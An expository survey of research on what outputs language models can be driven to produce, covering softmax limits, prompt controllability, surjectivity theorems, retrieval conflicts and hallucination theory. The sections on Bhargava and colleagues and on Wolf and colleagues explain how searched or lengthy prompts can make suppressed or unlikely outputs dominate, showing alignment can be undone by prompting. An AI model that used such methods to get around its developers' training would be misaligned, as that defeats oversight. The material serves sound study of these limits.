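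Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, checked models that people used for tokens that no h ranks first, which they called "unargmaxable" (argmax means picking the highest-scoring option). Their exact test, which includes the constants, either finds an h that puts the token first or proves that none exists. None of the seven language models they tested, including GPT-2, had an unargmaxable token. Thirteen of 143 translation models did, but nearly all the affected tokens were rare or garbled fragments, and only two were word stems. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports the same check on two more models, with no unargmaxable words in either. These tests cover only the output layer, so a token that passes could still need an h that the rest of the network never produces.

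Tokens that can never rank first are rare because models represent tokens in many dimensions. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) notes that random points in a high-dimensional space are likely all to be corners of their convex hull, even when the points far outnumber the dimensions. The bottleneck does exclude complete rankings of the vocabulary. A model with v tokens and d dimensions can produce at most on the order of v²ᵈ rankings, out of v! (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to v). For Olmo 3 8B, that is roughly 10⁴¹'⁰⁰⁰ out of 10⁴⁵⁸'⁰⁰⁰. Nearly every ranking is therefore impossible, but most differences between rankings involve tokens that are too improbable to appear.

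The limit is much looser for the tokens that do appear. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two dimensions are enough in theory to give the most likely next token its correct probability to any precision. This is plausible because tokens can be placed around a circle, where each one lies furthest out in its own direction. *Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) extends the result to a fairly large number of top tokens, even when the output layer's weights are random.

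Real text doesn't seem to require much more. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compares the predictions of the Pythia models, an open family, with how often each next token followed a given context in their training data. Izzo then fitted scores directly to those frequencies, using 2,560 dimensions and no neural network. The fit came far closer to the frequencies than the largest trained models did, so the limited number of dimensions can't be the main reason those models fail to match them. But the fit covered only about 84,000 contexts, and Izzo leaves open whether it would hold for many more.

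Godey and Artzi argue that the bottleneck harms models during training. The error signal that adjusts the earlier layers passes back through the output layer, where it lost 95 to 99% of its size in the models they measured. To test this separately from any limit on what a model can express, they invented a language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. In theory, a transformer, the usual kind of network for LLMs, can have weights that make the right repetition nearly certain with any vocabulary size. Their 106-million-parameter model learned the language with a small vocabulary, but with 131,072 symbols, training failed to find such weights at every learning rate they tried.

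## What a prompt can make a model say

Changing the prompt can make an almost impossible output almost certain. Researchers who study how much prompts can change a model's output borrow concepts from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering a system, such as an aircraft, through its inputs. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) write in *When control meets large language models* that control theory and language model research have converged faster since 2023.

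### Reachable sets and controllability

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) defines an LLM's reachable set as every output that some prompt can produce from a given starting context. The person steering the model chooses the prompt, which can come before or after the starting context, but cannot change the context itself. In a chat, for example, the starting context might be the developer's system message and the prompt might be the user's question. The definition excludes cases where the person writes the output in the model's place, but it includes cases where the prompt contains the output and asks the model to repeat it.

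A model is controllable if every string is reachable from every starting context. Because a single unreachable string is enough to fail this standard, Bhargava and colleagues also define a statistical version. It takes a list of starting contexts, each with a target output, and measures the share of targets that no prompt of k tokens or fewer can reach.

These definitions are informative mainly for greedy decoding. Under plain sampling, any string can follow any prompt, so every reachable set would contain every string.

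Bhargava and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia as starting contexts and searched automatically for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the most likely to come next. They tested three open models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. The search found such a prompt at least 97% of the time for the token that actually came next in the Wikipedia text, and at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens that were already most likely without the prompt. Some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. A token's low probability in one context therefore doesn't show that no prompt can make it the most likely.

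The models date from 2023, and the figures are lower bounds because a search can miss a prompt that exists. The 97% is also less impressive than it sounds, since "up to ten tokens" includes cases where the model would have chosen the true token with no prompt. The most important limitation is that every target was a single token, and making a model write a chosen paragraph is a very different task.

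The same paper also proves an upper bound, a condition that any reachable output must meet. The condition is calculated from how strongly the weight matrices can stretch a vector. But it applies to a single attention head, and a full model has many heads in many layers.

### The counting limit

Counting alone shows that short prompts cannot reach most longer outputs. Suppose the vocabulary has 10⁵ tokens. There are then (10⁵)¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens and (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ outputs of a hundred tokens. Greedy decoding produces one output per prompt, so from a given starting context, ten-token prompts can reach at most 10⁵⁰ of these outputs, or one in 10⁴⁵⁰. This limit holds for any weights, however the model is trained.

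When the output is a single token, there are far more prompts than possible outputs. There are 10⁵⁰ prompts for 10⁵ outputs, or 10⁴⁵ prompts per token, which is consistent with the high success rates that Bhargava and colleagues found.

Most strings of a hundred tokens are gibberish, but short prompts also miss most of the sensible ones. If just ten tokens make sense at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sensible passages, and ten-token prompts miss nearly all of them. With a vocabulary of 10⁵ tokens, being able to produce any of these passages on demand takes prompts of at least twenty tokens, since (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰, even if the prompts can be gibberish. If the prompt must also make sense, with ten options per step, it needs about a hundred tokens, so exact control in ordinary language requires a prompt roughly as long as the output.

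A prompt of that length can include the passage and ask the model to copy it. If the model copies reliably, a prompt can make it output any passage that fits, but the user has then supplied all of the content.

The limit applies to exact wording, which users rarely need. If we group outputs by meaning or effect, a short prompt may be enough to select a group, much as one word can determine whether a letter accepts or declines an invitation. Counting alone shows that some contents are out of reach only when there are more distinct contents than prompts.

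An agent's context also includes files and web pages. If those sources are fixed, each prompt still leads to one final answer, and the same limit applies. If they change between runs, the agent can give more answers than there are prompts, but the user doesn't choose among them.

### A theorem that every output has an input

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They ask whether a trained network is surjective, meaning that some input produces each possible output. A network whose weights are all zero isn't surjective, because it always gives the same output. They therefore ask whether a type of network is almost always surjective, that is, surjective for all weights except a set with zero volume, just as a line has zero area within a plane. They argue that training involves so many random factors that it will practically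 never end on such a set.

A transformer is a stack of blocks. Each block combines attention with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a component that processes the vector at each position separately. Most modern LLMs wrap both in pre-layer normalisation. The model first rescales the incoming vector x to a standard size, then applies the component f, and finally adds the original x back:

g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

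where LN is the rescaling. The results depend on this wrapping:

| Component | Almost always surjective? |
|---|---|
| Two-layer MLP alone | No |
| Attention alone | No |
| MLP or attention with pre-layer normalisation | Yes |
| Retention, a simplified form of attention | Yes |

A model's components may be unable to produce every output on their own, and the MLP shows why. A common kind of MLP replaces every negative number in its middle layer with zero, then multiplies the results by weights and adds them up. If all the weights leading to one entry of the output are positive, that entry can never fall below a fixed value, whatever the input. Such weights fill a positive volume of the space of possible weights, so they aren't isolated exceptions.

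The proof for the wrapped components takes only a few steps. Let y be the output we want.

1. The rescaled vector LN(x) can never be longer than some fixed length, however long x is. Since f is continuous, f(LN(x)) also has a maximum length. Call it M.
2. We need an x with f(LN(x)) + x = y, or equivalently x = y − f(LN(x)).
3. Let F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). Its length is never more than M plus the length of y, so F maps a large enough ball into itself.
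4. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous function from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it is. At that point x = F(x), which is the x we need.

With numbers instead of vectors, we can replace f(LN(x)) by 3 sin x, which always lies between −3 and 3. Suppose we want x + 3 sin x to equal 10. The sum is at most 10 at x = 7 and at least 10 at x = 13. It changes without jumps, so it must equal 10 somewhere in between. This depends on adding x back, because 3 sin x alone never reaches 10.

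If each block is surjective, so is the whole stack, since we can work backwards from the last block to the first. The proof requires only that f be continuous, so it holds regardless of the training data or the behaviour the developer rewarded. Softmax already gives every token a nonzero probability, but the theorem implies more. If some vector h ranks a token first, a longer vector in the same direction will usually bring that token's probability close to 1, and the theorem guarantees that some input produces this longer vector.

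But the theorem's input is a vector of continuous numbers for each position, and the theorem assumes that someone can set those numbers to any values. A user writing a prompt can choose only tokens, each of which has a fixed vector. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000 points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the vector whose existence the theorem proves will almost never be one of them. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorems do not directly apply to prompts. The result also concerns a single pass through the network, whereas generating text takes one pass per token.

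The theorem doesn't conflict with the counting limit, because its inputs are continuous vectors, which can take infinitely many values. It also uses as many input vectors as output vectors, while the counting example has ten prompt tokens controlling a hundred output tokens. With real tokens, prompts fall short even when they are as long as the output. There are as many hundred-token prompts as hundred-token outputs, so the prompts could reach every output only if each led to a different one. If two phrasings of a question get the same answer, there is some other output that no hundred-token prompt produces.

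Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors that made GPT-2's last layer produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article. The article appeared years after GPT-2 was trained, so the sentence came from the choice of input vectors. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that a model's ability to output a text is weak evidence that the text was in its training data, at least when the inputs are unusual. If the claim about agents is read as a claim about content, this sentence would count as supplied by whoever chose the vectors, not by the training.

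Even with continuous inputs, the theorem proves only that an input exists. Finding it may take too much computation, but Jiang and Haghtalab don't regard this as protection, since an attacker needs to succeed only some of the time. Someone working backwards from y must already know y, so the theorem gives no method for extracting facts the person lacks. Jiang and Haghtalab warn most strongly about robots, because camera images and sensor readings are closer to continuous inputs than words are, and a person may already know exactly which movement would do damage.

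Surjectivity doesn't imply ability either. Jiang and Haghtalab note that the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is surjective. It can output a proof of any theorem, but only if the input is that proof.

### How a prompt shifts the odds between behaviours

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove a result about text. They study unwanted behaviours that developers have made rare, but the same mathematics applies to harmless behaviours, such as answering in verse.

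They treat the model as a mixture of components, as if one of several writers produced each text. In the example there are two, one who writes verse and one who covers everything else:

P(text) = α × P_verse(text) + (1 − α) × P_other(text)

Here α is the weight of the verse component before the model has any prompt. Let it be 0.001, so that the odds against verse are 999 to 1. The prompt then changes these odds by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence:

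odds after the prompt = α / (1 − α) × P_verse(prompt) / P_other(prompt)

If a prompt is more probable under the verse component, the model's continuation is more likely to be verse. It's convenient to take logarithms, because the evidence from successive sentences then adds up. The unit is the nat, and 0.5 nats of evidence means that a sentence is e⁰·⁵, or about 1.65, times as probable under one component as under the other. To cancel odds of 999 to 1 takes ln 999 = 6.9 nats. At 0.5 nats per sentence, this takes about 14 sentences:

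| Sentences of verse in the prompt | Weight of the verse component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 14 | 52% |
| 20 | 96% |

Suppose training now makes verse a thousand times rarer, so that α is one in a million. A prompt then needs about 28 sentences to reach even odds of verse, only twice as many as before. The main point of the theorem is that the prompt length needed to bring a behaviour back grows only logarithmically as the behaviour becomes rarer.

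Wolf and colleagues call their framework Behavior Expectation Bounds. It scores every sentence from −1 to 1 for a given behaviour and sets limits on the model's average score. Their first theorem states that some prompt of length

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

brings the model's average score below γ + ε, where γ is the worst score the component is certain to stay under. Length is measured in sentences, β is the evidence per sentence in nats, and ε is a margin that one can make as small as one likes. For the verse example with ε = 0.1, the formula gives 21.2, so 22 sentences are enough.

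Each of the theorem's assumptions could fail in a real model. Any model can be written as a mixture, but the theorem requires a component that displays the behaviour on average after every possible prompt and keeps a fixed positive weight for texts of any length. Softmax doesn't guarantee this. It gives every poem a positive probability, but that probability can shrink towards zero as the poem gets longer, and the model may have no component that reliably writes verse. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a prompt can bring out every behaviour with nonzero probability.

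The components must also stay distinguishable, so that each further sentence provides at least β nats of evidence on average. This may not hold for a chat model that has learned to treat the user's text differently from its own. If a user pastes in a long poem and asks for a summary in prose, a good model will write prose, because a poem in the user's message is weak evidence about the style of the reply. The theorem also applies only to the next sentence, so a model could write one line of verse and then return to prose.

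Wolf and colleagues tested the account on Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from Meta. They could not extract the real components, so as a stand-in for one of them they used a copy of the model trained to display a behaviour. For traits such as low agreeableness, they estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and the evidence at 5 to 20 nats per sentence. An initial weight of e⁻³⁰ is about one in ten trillion, but six sentences would offset it even at 5 nats each. In the experiment with disagreeable text, the change took about three sentences. These figures depend on how well the stand-in matches anything inside the model, but they suggest that the 0.5 nats in the verse example may be far too low for some traits.

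Two extensions of the theorem matter for agents. In the first, a developer's fixed instructions count as evidence for the other component, so the prompt must be longer by an amount proportional to their length. In the second, the model's own replies also count, so answering the first few messages in prose makes verse less likely in the next answer. Generating many answers and keeping the one that best fits the developer's wishes helps less, because the required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. In the verse example, choosing the best of 100 would add about nine sentences.

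### Selecting a skill and supplying one

In this account, a prompt changes how much weight each component produced by training gets, but it doesn't create new components. Theoretical results on whether prompts are always limited in this way differ between models.

Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues argued in 2023 that prompts can bring out and combine skills a model already has, but may fail to teach one that needs a new pattern of attention. Their reasoning rests on how attention works. At each position, attention takes a weighted average over the earlier positions. Suppose three words of a question have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a prompt added in front takes half of the total weight, theirs fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. In the first layer, the scores that set these weights don't depend on the prompt, so the weights stay in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. The prompt can dilute what attention collects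 from the question in that layer and add something of its own, but it cannot make the model attend to the third word more than the first.

The argument is strongest for a single layer. With a second layer, the first layer's output depends on the prompt, so the second layer's scores do too, and the ratios there can change. The trained weights determine which changes are possible, and some weights allow any change.

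An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. Its own code never changes, yet it can run a program that someone writes tomorrow. Ruizhong Qiu and colleagues proved in 2024 that a transformer can work the same way. They showed that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that there is a single transformer with fixed weights that can compute any computable function, given a suitable prompt. The weights of such a model only enable it to follow the procedure that the prompt supplies, so the model is not merely selecting among skills.

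The proof applies to weights that mathematicians can specify, which may differ from those that pretraining produces. It also assumes that the context is long enough to hold all the intermediate steps. A trained LLM can follow written rules, such as those of a card game the user has just invented, but it makes mistakes. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it will complete a 1,000-step procedure without an error only about 37% of the time. Whoever writes the prompt must also know the procedure, unless the model works it out.

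Both arguments can therefore be correct. Whether a prompt can give a particular LLM a new skill depends on how close its training has brought it to being an interpreter, and we have to find that out by experiment. The answer also depends on what counts as new. Playing the invented card game is a new skill unless we describe it as following rules, which the model could already do.

### What happens with ordinary requests

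The results so far are about whether some prompt exists that produces a given output. Most users write a plain request and perhaps correct the model once or twice. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this works.

They simplified the problem by measuring one property of each output, such as its length or formality, instead of asking for exact strings. For a continuous property, they accepted any value within a set margin of the target. This leaves few possible outcomes, so the counting limit no longer matters. The controllable set contains the values reachable from nearly all starting contexts (at least 90% in their experiments).

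The method treats the model as a sealed box. It draws prompts at random from a distribution that the experimenter chooses, and records what comes out. The guarantee follows from the formula behind pass@k, since m independent attempts all miss an outcome of probability p or more with a chance of at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N possible outcomes, the chance of missing any of those that are at least this likely is no more than N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below a chosen risk δ, one needs

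m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

attempts, and at least N of them. For ten possible lengths, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this gives 104. If some length never appears in 104 attempts, an experimenter can be 95% confident that prompts of this kind produce it less than 5% of the time. A second theorem gives the number of starting contexts to sample. Neither requires any knowledge of the model's weights, but both apply only to the chosen distribution of prompts. When *GenCtrl* classes a value as unreachable, it means that these prompts rarely or never produce it, and a different prompt might.

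Cheng and colleagues tested three small open models trained to follow instructions: SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Each conversation began with an unrelated line. In the main task, the researchers then asked for a story with a specific formality score between 0 and 1, and a separate network scored the result. An automatic reply told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and measured scores, for up to five turns. The researchers also checked that stories at both ends of the scale exist, so the requests weren't impossible.

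Without examples, none of the models could cover the whole range within five turns, and all of them tended to write too formally. With five worked examples in the first request, two of the three covered it. Other tasks gave a different order. The table shows how much of the requested range was controllable with five examples and greedy decoding:

| Requested property | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
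|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | Not all | 100% | 100% |
| Length from 1 to 10 characters | Under 80% | Under 80% | 80% |
| Average word length from 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| An even or an odd number | Not all | 100% | Not all |

The low figures on the word-length task are partly due to its difficulty, since few people could readily write a sentence whose words average ten letters. Asking for an even number is easier, and SmolLM3-3B was usually right on that task. It still failed the controllability test because its answers depended on the irrelevant opening line. Its average accuracy alone would not have shown this dependence.

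After feedback, the models often overshot, turning a story that was too formal into one that was too informal, even though the feedback included the exact scores. Cheng and colleagues looked at three of Qwen3-4B's conversations and found that it mostly took the example with the nearest score and changed a few words. When they asked for a formality of about 26%, it wrote a line about being tired of the weather, following an example about being tired that had scored 25%.

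A model can also produce a full range of outputs without following requests for particular ones. Two of the image generators in the study produced the full range of colour saturation, but the saturation of each image had a correlation of less than 0.1 with the value requested.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that control is "surprisingly fragile" and depends heavily on the model and the task. Larger models did better, and in the Qwen family, control of formality improved up to the largest model tested, which had 14 billion parameters. When the request contained no examples, that model's stories were still about 0.25 away from the requested formality on average, compared with about 0.33 for random scores. The leading commercial models are much more capable and would probably do better on these tasks, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to them. An irrelevant opening can change the result,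 and it is worth testing any model for this effect.

These findings differ from those of Bhargava and colleagues because of who chooses the prompt. Their search could try any string of tokens, including strings that no person would write, until the target token ranked first. A user has a purpose and a few sentences to express it. Some prompt among 10⁵⁰ or more can therefore produce y even when the handful of natural ways to ask for y do not, as with the image generators.

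Only the first claim matters to a developer who wants to rule out an output, and ordinary testing can't refute it. Suppose each answer is either acceptable or not, so N = 2. If 368 typical requests produce no unacceptable answer, the formula gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such requests would. A service that handles a million requests a day could still give thousands of unacceptable answers, and the calculation doesn't cover a user who deliberately searches for a prompt that produces one.

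## Retrieved text, tools and new information

Building a simpler system can rule out certain outputs, which testing typical requests can't do. Suppose a company's help page has a search box that returns one unbroken passage of up to 200 tokens from the company's files. If the files hold a million tokens, a passage can start in at most a million places and have 200 different lengths, so the box has at most 200 million possible outputs. A vocabulary of 10⁵ tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 200 tokens, and the box can never return one that isn't in the files. The claim that an agent's outputs are bounded is true of this system on every reading. The box can still mislead people, for example by returning a rule without the exception in the next paragraph.

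*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator. The system answers questions that are in the database, solves well-formed arithmetic problems and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It may solve some problems that nobody has solved before, but it never makes up a fact.

Under plain sampling, retrieved passages in an LLM's context make some answers more likely than others, but they don't make any answer impossible. Experiments have measured how much the likelihoods change.

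### Documents that contradict what a model learned

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) used GPT-4o to generate 1,294 questions from web pages about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. They first recorded how six models answered each question without any document, then supplied the source page with the correct answer altered. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names slightly, heavily or comically, so that "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene" or "Blob Lawnface".

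The table shows what the models did when their own answer was right and the document was wrong:

| Model | Kept its own answer | Adopted the document's answer | Gave neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% |

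The paper's abstract gives a rate of over 60% for adopting false content, but that figure fits only the two GPT models. When the document was right and their own answers were wrong, the models adopted the document's answer 79 to 90% of the time.

Whether a model adopted a document's answer depended heavily on how far that answer was from the model's own. Asked for the maximum daily dose of a drug, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document; the correct figure was 30. It adopted the document's figure when that was 30 or 45, but went back to 20 when it was 3, 12 or 300. Across the dataset, models were less likely to adopt an answer the more Wu and colleagues had altered it, and less likely to give up their own answer if they had assigned it a high probability. What a model learned in training therefore partly determines which retrieved statements it repeats.

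The last column of the table is relevant to the content reading. One question was when a congressman became chairman of a committee. The correct year was 1976, GPT-4o's own answer was 1975, and the year in the altered document was 1987. With that document in its context, GPT-4o answered 1977. Some cases in the column may not be inventions like this one, because a model that samples its answers may give a different one on a second attempt even without a document. Adding four related documents to the context made GPT-4o and Claude Opus less likely to adopt the false answer, but it also lowered their accuracy and produced more answers that matched neither source.

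Those models date from 2024, and other experiments found very different rates. In a 2021 experiment by Longpre and colleagues, models kept the learned answer 47% of the time when the researchers swapped one name for another in the passage. In 2024, Xie and colleagues wrote fluent false passages instead, and models followed them 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, a preprint from May 2026, attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. A stronger model can evidently still adopt a believable falsehood from a document. The preprint cites an experiment in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that call for learned knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the context contained a highly plausible contradiction.

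Adjusting a single attention head may not reliably make a model favor either its documents or its learned facts. Researchers had identified some heads that promote the context and others that promote learned facts, but *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that heads can exchange these roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly. The learned facts may also be inconsistent with each other. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) points out that training data can contain contradictory versions of a fact, as one would expect for facts that change over time.

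### Documents that lack the answer

Retrieved text often leaves the question open without contradicting anything. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if someone could give a definite, plausible answer from it. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for answering which country he lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille. A sufficient context can still be wrong, because the definition doesn't require the answer to be true.

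Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort questions from three standard datasets by this definition, after checking that it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. When the context was insufficient, the leading models of the time still answered 35 to 62% of questions correctly. Many of these answers came from training, and some were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. Others combined training with the passages. In one example, the passages listed the actresses in a film, but the role one of them played in a television series had to come from the model's training. A few cases were probably errors by the automatic rater.

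Retrieval improved accuracy overall but made models less likely to abstain. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 100% of questions without documents and 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context makes a model more confident. Even when the context was sufficient to answer the question, models usually gave a wrong answer more often than they abstained.

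A separate program decided whether to release each answer, using the model's stated confidence and a judgement of whether the context was sufficient. This raised accuracy among the released answers by 2 to 10%. Training models on examples with the answer "I don't know" worked less well, and the retrained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. A company that wants answers only from its own files therefore needs a check outside the generator, though that check will also make mistakes.

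### Why models invent facts

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. No accurate source gives any of these dates, and three different dates can't all come from one mistaken source. If the unit in the content reading is a fact, answers like these are counterexamples to it.

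The explanation is statistical and holds even if the training data contains no errors. If each training example gives one person's birthday, a model can't infer the birthday of anyone the data omits, because birthdays follow no pattern. An example set aside at random can stand in for a new question. The person in it is missing from the remaining examples exactly when that person appears only once in the data. The share of examples about people who appear once, called the singleton rate, therefore estimates the chance that the next question concerns someone the data omits. Alan Turing devised this estimator.

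A base model learns to match its training text, so it produces dates about as often as the text does. For an unseen person, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, one should therefore expect the base model to be wrong on roughly 20% of birthday questions or more. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

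where s is the singleton rate, m is the number of wrong answers to each question, and δ measures how badly the model is calibrated. (A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance.) With s = 0.2, m = 364 and N = 100 million, the limit is about 0.18 − δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is 0.9 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

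Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because an overconfident or underconfident model could lower its penalty by rescaling its probabilities. But a badly calibrated model can avoid the limit, as the database with a calculator does. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the view that invented facts are inevitable. They think invented facts persist after pretraining partly because of how models are tested. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing.

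"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes giving one point for a correct answer and none for declining to answer, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. A model that is right with probability p then gains p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) points on average by answering, which is positive only when p > t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a search can fail and the model must still choose between guessing and declining to answer.

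An earlier version of this theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defines hallucination without reference to truth. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a statement counts as a fact in that version if it belongs to the support of the distribution that the training documents come from. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a correct new theorem. This is an odd definition of error, but a good description of content that the model was not supplied with.

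### What an embedding search can return

Retrieval also has a limit that applies before the generator receives any text. Many search programs use embeddings: a neural network turns the query and each document into vectors of d numbers, and the program returns the k documents whose vectors have the highest dot products with the query's. The number of dimensions limits which rankings are possible, as it does in the output layer of an LLM, which scores tokens in much the same way.

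Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a limit for n documents when all vectors have length one. Suppose that for every set of k documents there is a query that returns exactly that set, with each document in it scoring at least 2γ higher than any document outside. Then

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The proof is geometric:

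1. Take two different sets, S and T. Some document i is only in S, and some document j is only in T. The query for S must score i at least 2γ above j, and the query for T must do the reverse.
2. Two vectors of length one are at most 2 apart. It follows that the two queries' vectors must be at least 2γ apart.
3. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ.
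4. In d dimensions, volume grows with the dth power of the radius, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ of the small balls fit.

With a margin of γ = 0.1, a search needs embeddings with at least 52 dimensions to be able to return any set of 10 documents from a million. It needs at least 425 dimensions for any set of 100, and at least 3,296 for any set of 1,000. Web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096. The limit disappears as γ approaches zero, but a practical system needs some margin to withstand noise and rounding.

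Retrieval needs more dimensions than the theorem's minimum. Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without requiring them to represent any language, until every pair of documents had a query that returned it. For 100 documents, this took more than 18 dimensions, compared with the theorem's minimum of 4.

They then built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short documents about people and the things they like. Its 1,000 questions take the form "Who likes apples?", and each has two correct documents. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents among their first 100 results. The number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation. In a version with 46 documents, freely adjusted vectors of 12 dimensions were enough to solve the task, yet models with 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions didn't solve it even when allowed 20 results per question. Training on similar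 questions hardly helped, so the models' training or design must have other weaknesses.

Other search methods did better on the same test. An ordinary keyword method came close to a perfect score, but its score fell by almost 90% when Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the documents with synonyms. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly when given all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions in its context.

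The theorem limits which combinations of documents a single query can return, but it does not stop individual documents from being retrieved. A document gets the highest possible score when the query vector equals its own, so any document with a distinct vector can rank first if some wording of the query produces that vector. An agent that searches repeatedly can also collect, one at a time, documents that no single query returns together.

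### An unknown coin toss

The best argument for a bound on agents concerns information instead of text. In information theory, the mutual information I(X; W) is the number of bits by which learning X reduces one's uncertainty about W. The data processing inequality, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state it, applies when W affects X, and someone computes Y from X alone, with or without random draws. Then

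I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Processing can preserve or lose information about W, but it can't add any.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in a closed room and an agent has to report the result. Let W be the result and X everything the agent has, including its weights, its prompt and its random draws. None of this depends on the coin, so I(X; W) = 0, and therefore I(Y; W) = 0 for any report Y. The report will be right half the time, however large the model is and however long it reasons. A hundred agents discussing the question will do no better if none of them has seen the coin. The agent can output "heads", and at least one of twenty independent guesses will almost certainly be right, but the agent can't tell which.

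This bound is real, and it is consistent with the earlier points about invented facts. If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, the model can still output a date that nobody supplied, but that date is a random guess among 365 and carries no information about when the person was born.

If the agent has a tool that photographs the coin, a clear photograph supplies the missing bit, and the agent's report can be right every time. If image recognition reads the photograph correctly only 90% of the time, the reading supplies about 0.53 bits, and no amount of reasoning about that one reading can make the report more than 90% reliable. Taking more photographs can make it more reliable, since a majority vote of three readings with independent errors is right about 97% of the time.

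Retrieval ordinarily means fetching something from a store, and no store contained the result in the photograph before the camera recorded it. Similarly, the report of three failing tests in the login example didn't exist until the agent ran the tests. An agent could even have a robot toss a second coin, causing the event it then reports. A defender of the claim could widen "retrieval" to cover anything that enters the context from outside, but the claim would then be only that information about the world has to reach an agent from the world. That is equally true of people and measuring instruments, and it excludes no particular output. A developer who wants a bound that does exclude some outputs has to specify which tools the agent has and what they can reach.

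### What computation can add

The inequality still allows an agent without such tools to tell people something new. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model processes the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, so it doesn't receive the letters one by one. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the correct answer, 1. The prompt contained everything needed both times, and the extra computation produced the answer.

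Factoring shows the same thing on a larger scale. The number 8,633 has only one pair of prime factors, 89 and 97. The product of two 300-digit primes also determines its factors, but no publicly known method can find them in a practical time on an ordinary computer. In Claude Shannon's theory of information, anyone who has the product already has all the information about the factors, because only one pair is possible. Yet an agent that computed the factors would tell that person something new, which they could check with one multiplication.

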